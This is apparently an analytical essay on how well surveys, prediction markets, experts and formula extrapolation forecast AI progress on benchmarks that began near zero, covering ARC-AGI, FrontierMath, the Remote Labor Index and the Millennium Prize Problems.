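Some of the commercial models' gain may have come from familiarity with the format. In testing, ARC Prize gave models each puzzle as rows of numbers and did not mention ARC or its colors. Gemini 3 Deep Think still used the correct color for each number in its reasoning. Knoop took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC material, whether by accident or on purpose. This weakens the scores as evidence of general reasoning, and it gives forecasters another reason to expect a well-known benchmark to be solved quickly.

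### Four teams pass 85%

In the same review, Knoop wrote that closing the remaining gap to 85% was now mostly engineering, but that reaching that score as efficiently as the contest required still depended on "science and ideas". He gave no date or probability, but anyone who agreed with him had reason to expect contest entries to lag well behind commercial models in 2026.

Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* had stood at 30% at some point in 2025, and was at 45% in June 2026. In the spring, one trader, apparently an automated one, bet on No and estimated the chance at 12%. The argument ran as follows:

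1. The best entry within the contest's limits had scored 24%.
2. Even the best commercial model, with no such limits, had reached only about 77%.
3. A contest entry would have to gain 61 points in eight months.
4. ARC Prize had announced version 3, which suggested that the organizers did not expect anyone to win on version 2.
5. Version 1 had resisted for years, and version 2 was harder by design.

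Each step sounds sensible, but the estimate was badly off. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%.

The trader's third step overstated the distance from 24% to 85%. That rise multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 18, and commercial systems had multiplied theirs by more than twice as much in eight months of 2025. They used far more computing per puzzle, so the comparison could not show that a contest team would succeed, but it did suggest that 12% was low.

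Contest teams used the same kind of hardware in both years, so most of the improvement must have come from better models and methods. The 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion parameters. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model nearly seven times that size, within the contest's limits in 2026. It could write about 62,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each test grid, enough for a long chain of reasoning. Advances in commercial AI reached the contest through open models sooner than the trader expected. Far more teams also entered. Faisal counts 8,466 across the version 2 and version 3 contests, compared with 1,455 in 2025.

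### The prize that changed its meaning

By then the Grand Prize no longer required a score of 85%. In March 2026, ARC Prize guaranteed that year's version 2 Grand Prize to the best open-source solution in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Under the terms in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, judges would use six criteria to choose the best write-up, which would receive $275,000. Reaching 85% would earn a separate $150,000 bonus, which the organizers intended to carry over to 2027 if nobody qualified.

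In 2025 a team had to score 85% to win the Grand Prize. In 2026 the organizers would award it even if every team fell short of that score, so a forecaster who was certain that nobody would reach 85% could still have expected a winner.

The Manifold market's rules were ambiguous. The main condition was a winning score of at least 85%, but under another clause, if the organizers changed the threshold, the outcome would depend on whether they paid whatever they called the ARC Grand Prize. If that clause applied, Yes had been close to certain since March. The June price of 45% therefore combines an estimate of AI progress with a guess about how someone would interpret the rules, and nobody can separate the two.

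Chen's score of 91.25% satisfies the main condition, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that he also received the Grand Prize, the first awarded in the contest's history. The market should therefore resolve Yes under either reading.

Traders gave a 49% chance that the Grand Prize would be claimed by the end of 2025, which did not happen, and a 45% chance that it would be claimed by the end of 2026, which did. The two markets look less like a failure together than either does alone, because a calibrated forecaster would expect about one success in two at those probabilities, though two cases are very few.

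### Version 3 and its launch scores

Version 3 replaces the static puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and gets no instructions, rules or goal, so it has to experiment to learn what its actions do and how to win. When ARC Prize announced the launch on March 25, 2026, it reported that humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%.

The scoring method affects what a figure like 0.26% means. As *Schema* (2026) explains, the score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with a person playing for the first time. For each completed level, the efficiency is

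e = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. The score for a game is a weighted average of these efficiencies, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and levels the agent never finishes count as zero. A game's score cannot exceed what the agent would get for completing the same levels at human speed.

In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first level at human speed scores 1/21, or about 5%. An agent that completes all six but needs ten times as many actions as a person scores (1/10)², or 1%. The second agent gets the lower score even though it finished the whole game. A near-zero score on version 3 is therefore even harder to interpret than one on MATH, where a model got full credit for a right answer however long it took.

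Progress looked slow at first. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and both models scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Then, on July 29, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With those settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official setup.

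Chollet decided that such results counted if they used general settings available to every customer, but not if they used software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes scores from two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

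| Date in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 25 | Frontier AI at launch | 0.26% | – |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A question about the best score on that date could have resolved at 63% or at nearly 100%, depending on which setup its author had in mind. That gap is wider than the one in the dispute over GPT-4's calculator. Either figure is far above the 0.26% of just over five months earlier. Some of the rise reflects the squared efficiency term, since an agent that halves its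 actions can quadruple its score on a level without completing anything new.

The organizers' predictions at launch were too vague to check against this. Knoop had written in December 2025 that he and his colleagues thought version 3 would "require new ideas". Testing that would require knowing what OpenAI had changed between models and which changes were new ideas. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argued that anyone who believes artificial general intelligence is possible should expect such a system to solve version 3 eventually, because ordinary people can. That forecast has no date by which it could be proved wrong. Neither man had said that a score near 100% was unlikely within six months, so it would be unfair to count their remarks as failed forecasts.

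### A perfect score and an unclaimed prize

The version 3 prize again separates models from contest entries. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for an agent that scores 100%, again offline and with published code. Contest entries are limited to one graphics processor and nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost about $19,000, or $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set.

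Tufa Labs won the 2026 version 3 contest with 72.56%, but the prize remains unclaimed. A market on "a perfect score by the end of 2026" could resolve Yes because of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though a market on the prize resolves No. The prize threshold is also stricter than on version 2, where a team could miss one puzzle in seven and still qualify. On version 3, a team must finish every level.

Contest entries were already much closer to commercial models than they had been a year earlier, when the verified scores on version 2 were 24% for contest entries and 54% for commercial models. Contest teams then passed the best commercial version 2 score of December 2025 in less than a year. The Manifold traders who expected a winning score around 40% in 2025 were therefore too early by at most a year. The trader who gave 12% in the spring of 2026 made the opposite mistake, starting from the previous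 contest's 24% when open models were already catching up with systems that scored 77%.

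## Surveys and personal forecasts by people who follow AI closely

Traders on the ARC markets could react to every new score, so their prices reflect both old expectations and recent news. The two are easier to separate in a survey from the winter of 2024–25, because the best score on one of its benchmarks jumped from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The organizers compared the answers people gave before and after the jump.

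### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who came mostly through social media, a newsletter and the organizers' own contacts. Eli Lifland had also underestimated progress on MATH in 2021.

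Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. General skepticism about AI therefore can't explain any forecasts of theirs that were too low.

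### FrontierMath before and after o3

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI published in November 2024, consists of several hundred original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Each answer is a number, matrix or other object that a program can check, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Roughly a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level.

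When the survey opened, the best FrontierMath score was 2.0%, from preliminary tests in which each model had a single trial. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, the model that also passed 85% on the first ARC test, and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The organizers changed the survey's figure to 24%, their guess at what o3 would score on a budget comparable to the cost of human experts, and marked it as unconfirmed.

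The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. This looks like an excellent forecast from a near-zero score, but it combines two groups that were both wrong:

| When people answered | Best score they could see | Approximate median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before o3 | 2% | 10% | 40.7% |
| After o3 | 24% | 50% | 40.7% |
| All respondents | – | 40% | 40.7% |

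The medians for the two groups are approximate because Epoch AI says only that they were "around 30%" too low and 10% too high, respectively. These must be percentage points, since Binksmith and colleagues write that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the early group's median for the end of 2025.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people across the whole survey made their forecasts before OpenAI announced o3, and 275 made theirs after. The overall median therefore depended on the timing of the announcement. If OpenAI had waited until February, the published median would probably have been near 10%, and people would now cite the survey as another serious underestimate.

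The early group's median forecast was near 10%, a fivefold rise from 2% in 13 months, but OpenAI reached more than double that score within three weeks of the survey's opening. The benchmark was only about six weeks old by then, so the 2% may partly have reflected how little anyone had tried to do well on it, as with MATH in 2021.

Readers had some reason to distrust OpenAI's figure, because the company had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to all the problems and solutions except 50 held-out questions. But even the 18.7% from Epoch AI's own test was well above the early median.

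People who answered after the announcement made the opposite error, though a smaller one. Their median overstated the odds of a right answer by a factor of about 1.5, while the early median understated them by a factor of about six. Epoch AI's analyst made the later group's mistake too, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The analyst had thought even 75% was reasonable, since a model that could do most of the graduate-level problems would score about that much. Looking back, the analyst blamed two things:

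- The difficulty levels did not match what models found hard, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without proving it.
- The jump from 2% to 25% had carried too much weight.

Part of the overshoot also came from comparing different tests. OpenAI had measured the score respondents started from, while Epoch AI, whose figures tend to be lower, measured the final one.

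*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* warned against making too much of OpenAI's scores. Its author doubted that longer reasoning could help much beyond a certain point, and suspected that OpenAI hadn't mentioned olympiad problems because its models did poorly on them. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had given its model far more time than ordinary users get, and that the model often used the time to find and fix its own mistakes. The author then added a correction. In July 2025 a later OpenAI model reached the olympiad gold-medal cutoff. The warning was right about the FrontierMath forecasts, but one of the reasons given for it was largely wrong.

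Manifold's first market on the same question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, put every score from 30% to 100% in a single answer, so the site had to open a replacement with finer ranges. In late October 2025, traders in the replacement market gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and only 9% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the result fell two months later. The best score was already far from zero when they made this forecast, so it is useful here only for comparison.

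### The other benchmarks in the survey

The four other benchmarks all started well above zero:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
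| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

On RE-Bench, a model's starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so scores can exceed 1.

The forecasts were too low for Cybench and too high for SWE-bench Verified. The organizers told respondents that the best Cybench score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publicizing high scores on a hacking test because the scores might attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, several respondents argued that scores climb quickly through the middle of an S-curve and that developers were working hard on this benchmark in particular. Epoch AI considers those arguments sound and could not fully explain why the result was lower than forecast.

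Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate and may have been slightly less so. Recent information did help. Respondents who answered after the o3 announcement were about twice as likely to rank in the top 41 of 413 as those who answered before it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranked 41st overall and 8th among the 138 early forecasters, which means the top 41 included 8 of the early group and 33 of the 275 who answered later.

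A few days before the survey opened, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini urged people to write down their own forecasts. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) observed that many people held very confident opinions about where AI was going and would have been equally confident five years earlier. Some of the AI Digest respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, which allows a check for overconfidence. About 81% of the 684 usable ranges across the five benchmarks contained the result, compared with only 58% of the ranges for the combined revenue of three AI companies. Respondents were therefore overconfident about revenue but much less so about benchmarks, at least in this group, where two-thirds had seen the most important news of the season.

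The survey also included goals that no model had reached, in the form of danger ratings that OpenAI gives its own models:

| OpenAI rating reached by the end of 2025? | Median probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium for cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
| Medium for acting autonomously | 65% | Yes |
| High for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than giving each event a 50% chance. Respondents were right that models would hardly invent new kinds of weapon. But they did not expect models to give useful help to people with little training, and such help was also enough for the high rating. The biosecurity experts made a similar error about AI and virology.

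These outcomes are less objective than test scores because OpenAI decides its own ratings. It also rewrote its rules in April 2025. In May 2025, the organizers said they could not resolve the weapons question, but Epoch AI later counted it as a Yes.

### What mathematicians and test creators expected

Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who looked at sample FrontierMath problems before the benchmark's release, expected them to remain hard for AI for at least several years. He thought that in the near term only an expert in the relevant area could solve them, or perhaps a graduate student in a related field using AI and algebra software.

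A score of 24% six weeks later did not necessarily contradict Tao's remark, since a model could have earned it on the undergraduate-level problems alone, but later results did. By mid-2026, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that the best score on the original three difficulty levels would be at least 80% that year. Even a model that solved every easier problem would need to solve one in five of the research-level ones to score 80%. Tao's remark has no exact deadline or threshold, but "several years" was too long on any ordinary reading.

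Humanity's Last Exam, another very hard test, came with a forecast of much faster progress. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI published the test in January 2025, with expert-level questions from many academic subjects. The leading models scored below 10%, but the paper introducing the test said that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year.

Whether this came true depends on whether a text-only result with tools counts. In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, which used outside tools and answered only the questions without images. In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on the whole test without tools, and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code. The forecast can't be scored because it said "plausibly" instead of giving a probability. Still, the test's creators named a figure that was about right or somewhat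 too high when models had single-digit scores, while Tao's expectation for FrontierMath was much too low.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on AI forecasting and is now at METR, finished third in the 2025 survey. She answered on December 13, 2024, a week before the o3 announcement, and was one of two early forecasters in the top 16.

Cotra reviewed her own survey forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly all the benchmarks that models had already partly solved, but underestimated it on FrontierMath, the only one in the survey that started near zero. Because she made the forecasts on the same day, a generally cautious or enthusiastic outlook can't explain errors in both directions, though this is only one person and one near-zero test.

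In January 2026 Cotra made ten forecasts about tasks that she thought AI could not yet do. Half were tasks she gave about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year, and half were harder versions at about 20%. In August she checked them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

| Area | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
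| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
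| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December 31. With more than four months left, three of the easier tasks were done or probably done, and the journal paper was arguably done too. That is consistent with good calibration, though Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had underestimated progress most in mathematics.

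Cotra's table is limited as evidence because she relied heavily on two AI models to score the tasks, and they scored the birthday party task differently. She also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which she thinks makes them easier for AI than most work of similar value.

By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and programs had checked them. When Cotra posted about this on X, several people replied that they didn't think agents could explain their research well enough to write a journal paper on their own. She decided her journal-paper forecast had been "beaten in spirit", since she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made it.

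In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the lowest difficulty. This doesn't settle Cotra's 20% forecast, because top players succeed at much harder settings, but it is rapid progress toward a goal that still looked distant in the summer.

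Cotra's most obvious forecasting error of 2026 involved a measure on which models were already well above zero. In January she predicted that by December models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, up from about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In a review of the forecast in Planned Obsolescence, she raised her year-end estimate to over 100 hours.

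### The survey for 2026 and the Remote Labor Index

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with answers due by January 25. One question, about the best score on the Remote Labor Index, clearly involved a benchmark on which models scored near zero at the time.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The professionals' original work took more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Passing by luck is almost impossible. When the index came out in late 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects.

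Manifold ran a market on the same question, and Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* shows these probabilities from early 2026:

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10% to 20% | 20% |
| 20% to 30% | 24% |
| 30% to 50% | 29% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The traders' median forecast was about 30%, twelve times the score at release. They predicted a much larger rise than the people who, a year earlier, had seen models score 2% on FrontierMath and expected about 10%. They also allowed for a wide range of outcomes, unlike the MATH forecasters of 2021.

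The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. Both figures are only about half the market's median, with five months left. But the odds of success had grown about sevenfold in roughly eight months, and they need to grow only another 2.3-fold to go from 15.8% to 30%. At the earlier pace that would take three to four months, so the traders' median was still a reasonable forecast in July.

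Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and a full computer with professional software. It also added a second AI that criticized drafts until it accepted them or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, while the human professionals had charged about $600 on average, so this should satisfy the survey's rule that AI must not cost more than a person.

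An automated judge would have misled a forecaster who used it to follow progress between official results. The center built one and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's entries included a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had asked for was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, which current AI systems do unreliably.

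The center also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. METR's software measurements, in which longer tasks are harder for AI, are therefore of little use for forecasting this index.

The 2026 survey also covered Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025. The best score was already 18.8%, so this was not a near-zero question. In early 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 80% or more at 13%. By mid-year, traders in the site's general market on AI in 2026 put it at almost 99%. Epoch AI corrected faulty problems that June, which probably contributed to the rise, since the survey's rules allowed a corrected version.

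### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Millennium Prize Problems have no partial scores, and before September 2026 AI had solved none of them. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve at least one by 2040. Other people gave probabilities for much earlier dates.

One forecast was far too early. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public claims about that year, the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. The series began with o1 and included o3, whose results on mathematics tests were new and startling, so this looks like a clear case of reading too much into early successes. However, it was one confident remark on social media, and a review of such remarks will contain many bold ones.

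On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on August 28 the company assigned about 10,000 AI agents to the problem, and that within 88 hours they had proved the equations can break down under extreme conditions.

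*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of the prime numbers. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for checking proofs. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed every step. Alpöge published no conventional paper in English, so the proof might not have met a strict reading of Cotra's forecast, which was about writing a journal article.

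Manifold's market on AI in 2026 included the possibility that a Millennium problem would be solved with "some AI assistance", and both proofs meet that condition. In early 2026 a separate market, Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, stood at 27%. Its title gave the end of 2028 as the deadline, but trading was due to close a year earlier. If traders thought success was equally likely in every month, 27% implied a 7% to 10% chance by early September 2026, depending on which deadline they had in mind.

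One trader had asked how the market would distinguish a machine solving a problem from a mathematician using a computer for one step. The reply was that a proof like that of the four-color theorem, in which a computer checked a long list of cases for human mathematicians, would not count. The Riemann proof could have started a long argument on this point because Alpöge worked on it with Claude, but there is much less to dispute in the case of OpenAI's 10,000 agents.

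Like other questions with distant deadlines, these markets could resolve early only as a Yes. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a Metaculus question, avoids this problem because it asks who will solve the next one, not when, so a human proof could also have resolved it early as a No. In late 2025, its 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. If the question's judges accept the Navier–Stokes proof as AI's work, those forecasters thought the wrong outcome more likely, though 38% was a far better estimate than most people gave for olympiad gold four years earlier.

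## Extrapolation by formula from near-zero scores

Extrapolating by formula means fitting a curve to the scores so far and reading off a later point. Anyone can check the working, whereas most people in these surveys and markets never explained how they arrived at their numbers. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters' medians did not beat a rule that extended past trends, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives as its best guess that extrapolating trends has historically worked better than intuition alone. But a new benchmark on which models fail almost every question has hardly any trend to extend.

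### Estimates in the benchmark papers

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH in 2021, they estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, "assuming a log-linear scaling trend". This means that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. They don't show the calculation, but the scores of their smallest and largest GPT-2 models reproduce it:

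1. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters is about 1.18 tenfold steps, and it raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%.
2. That is a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold step.
3. A score of 40% is 33.1 points above 6.9%, or about 26 more steps.
4. Multiplying 1.5 billion by 10²⁶ gives roughly 10³⁵.

Fifteen months later, the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 43.4% with majority voting. It had about 10²⁴ times fewer parameters than the estimate.

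The forecast failed mainly because it assumed that developers would keep training and testing models in the same way and only make them bigger. Extended to 540 billion parameters, the size of Google's PaLM, the straight line gives about 10%, close to PaLM's actual score of 8.8%. This is partly luck, since PaLM's own scores rose much faster with size than the line does. Minerva, which was the same model with more mathematical training and a better way of choosing answers, scored 50.3%.

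Hendrycks and colleagues did not make that assumption about the future. They presented the figure as a reason to look for new algorithms, which they said large gains would require. Their argument that size alone would not be enough holds up fairly well. The formula could not predict when better methods would arrive, so anyone who wanted a date had to guess. Even so, Planned Obsolescence later took the paper to imply that high scores were some way off.

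OpenAI researchers made a similar estimate for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote that they could "naively extrapolate" from their results that a model trained on the same 7,500 problems would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80%. They thought their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more training data to reach that score.

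The same paper contains evidence that such estimates would not last. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A 6-billion-parameter model also scored 20.6% when it wrote out its steps, compared with 5.2% when it gave only an answer. On MATH, however, writing out steps lowered scores that same year.

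*TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% on GSM8K for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly eight million times fewer than the estimate. The model was combined with a verifier and a large set of new exercises that GPT-3.5 had written, with solutions in Python. The small model thus benefited from a much larger one, and the condition about training data no longer held. Models that wrote out their steps did not start near zero on GSM8K, so it serves here only for comparison, but the estimate failed for the same reason as the one for MATH.

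### Measuring progress in log-odds

A straight-line forecast in percentage points eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by working in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69, whether that takes a model from 1% to about 2% or from 50% to 67%. If capability grows steadily and scores follow a logistic S-curve, the log-odds rise in a straight line.

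There is some evidence that the log-odds scale suits benchmarks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the scores of six AI systems on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The harder test lowered every system's score by roughly the same amount in log-odds, but not in percentage points. Six systems is a small sample, and two multiple-choice exams may not represent other kinds of test.

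The MATH estimate depends heavily on the choice of scale. Between the smallest and largest GPT-2 models, the log-odds of a correct answer rose from −2.86 to −2.60, or about 0.22 per tenfold increase in size. Reaching 40%, a log-odds of −0.41, would take about ten more tenfold increases in size, for a total of roughly 10¹⁹ parameters. The two estimates use the same two scores but differ by a factor of 10¹⁶. Both are far too high because a curve based on size cannot account for better training.

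Log-odds also give a clearer picture of how badly the 2021 crowd missed on MATH:

| | Score | Log-odds | Gain since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score when the contest opened | 6.9% | −2.60 | – |
| Crowd median for June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| Crowd median for June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | 2.68 |
| Actual score in June 2022 | 50.3% | 0.01 | 2.61 |

The crowd expected a gain of 2.68 by June 2025, and models made 97% of that gain by the first of the four dates.

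Progress on FrontierMath was similarly uneven. The score rose from 2%, the figure shown when the survey for 2025 opened, to 40.7% at the end of that year, an increase of 3.52 in log-odds. OpenAI's o3 announcement, which raised the survey's figure to 24%, accounts for 2.74 of that increase, and the remaining year added only 0.78. In percentage points, the first jump is a smaller share of the total, 22 of 38.7 points.

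### Three simple rules

The table compares the median forecasts people made at the time with three rules that use no expert opinion: assuming no change, extending a straight line through the last two scores, and extending a straight line through the log-odds of those scores.

| Benchmark and target date | Scores available | No change | Straight line | Log-odds line | People | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
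| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 6.9% | – | – | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9%, 50.3% | 50.3% | 85% | 89% | 64% to 74% | 69.6% |
| MATH, end of 2024 | 50.3%, 69.6% | 69.6% | 99% | 89% | – | 94.8% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% | 2% | – | – | 10% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2%, 24% | 24% | Over 100% | Nearly 100% | 50% | 40.7% |

Neither trend rule produces a forecast for the two rows that start from a near-zero score, because each benchmark had only one score available and calculating a slope requires at least two. The human forecasts were much too low in both cases, but more accurate than predicting no change.

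Once a second score was available, both trend rules overshot. For MATH in June 2023, the straight line was about 15 points too high and the log-odds line more than 19. Steinhardt's forecast in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* was much closer, at 71%. He assumed that the straight-line trend would slow, but chose the amount by judgment. Slowing the log-odds line by the same proportion gives 78%, which is still too high.

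Extrapolation did worse on FrontierMath. If the 2% score dates from the benchmark's release, about six weeks before the o3 announcement, a straight line through that score and o3's passes 100% in May 2025. The log-odds line can't exceed 100%, but it passes 99.9% by late April. Predicting no change was more accurate than either, and the people who answered after the announcement were more accurate still.

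The trend rules did best on MATH between June 2023 and the end of 2024, a period that began with the score at about 70%. The straight line missed by about 4 points and the log-odds line by about 6. Their slopes were based on a normal year of progress, and the score could rise by only about 30 more points, which left little room for a large error.

Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* instead based its formula on many series of records. These came from 25 categories of speedrunning, in which players try to finish video games as fast as possible. The size of each new improvement depended in a regular way on how many records had come before, and a model built on this pattern predicted better than assuming no improvement. Machine-learning benchmarks have much shorter histories, too short to settle whether the same model works for them.

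### Too few right answers to fit a curve

Suppose a benchmark has 300 questions and the best model scores 2%, which is six right answers. Another 300 questions of the same kind might easily give four or nine. To find the range of true success rates consistent with the result, we can look for the rates at which six would be surprising:

- If the true rate were 0.7%, the model would get six or more right only about 2.5% of the time.
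- If the true rate were 4.3%, it would get six or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time.

The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. It is narrow in percentage points, at less than 4, but wide in log-odds, at 1.8, which is about as much as the 2021 crowd expected MATH to gain in its first three years. A model that scored 50% on the same test would have an interval of about 44% to 56%, which is only 0.46 wide in log-odds.

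A slope is even less certain than a single score. If the next model gets nine questions right instead of six, for a score of 3%, its log-odds are 0.42 higher, and at that rate it would take nine more models to pass 50%. But if we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.6 to 1.5. At the top of that range, the third model from now would pass 50%, while the bottom would mean that models are getting worse.

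Even a large test can leave this kind of extrapolation very uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their models on 5,000 problems, but sampling error alone still gives the 1.5-point difference between the two GPT-2 models an interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.4 points. Across that interval, the calculation above gives anywhere from about 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁹ parameters for 40% accuracy. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, since both models answered the same problems.

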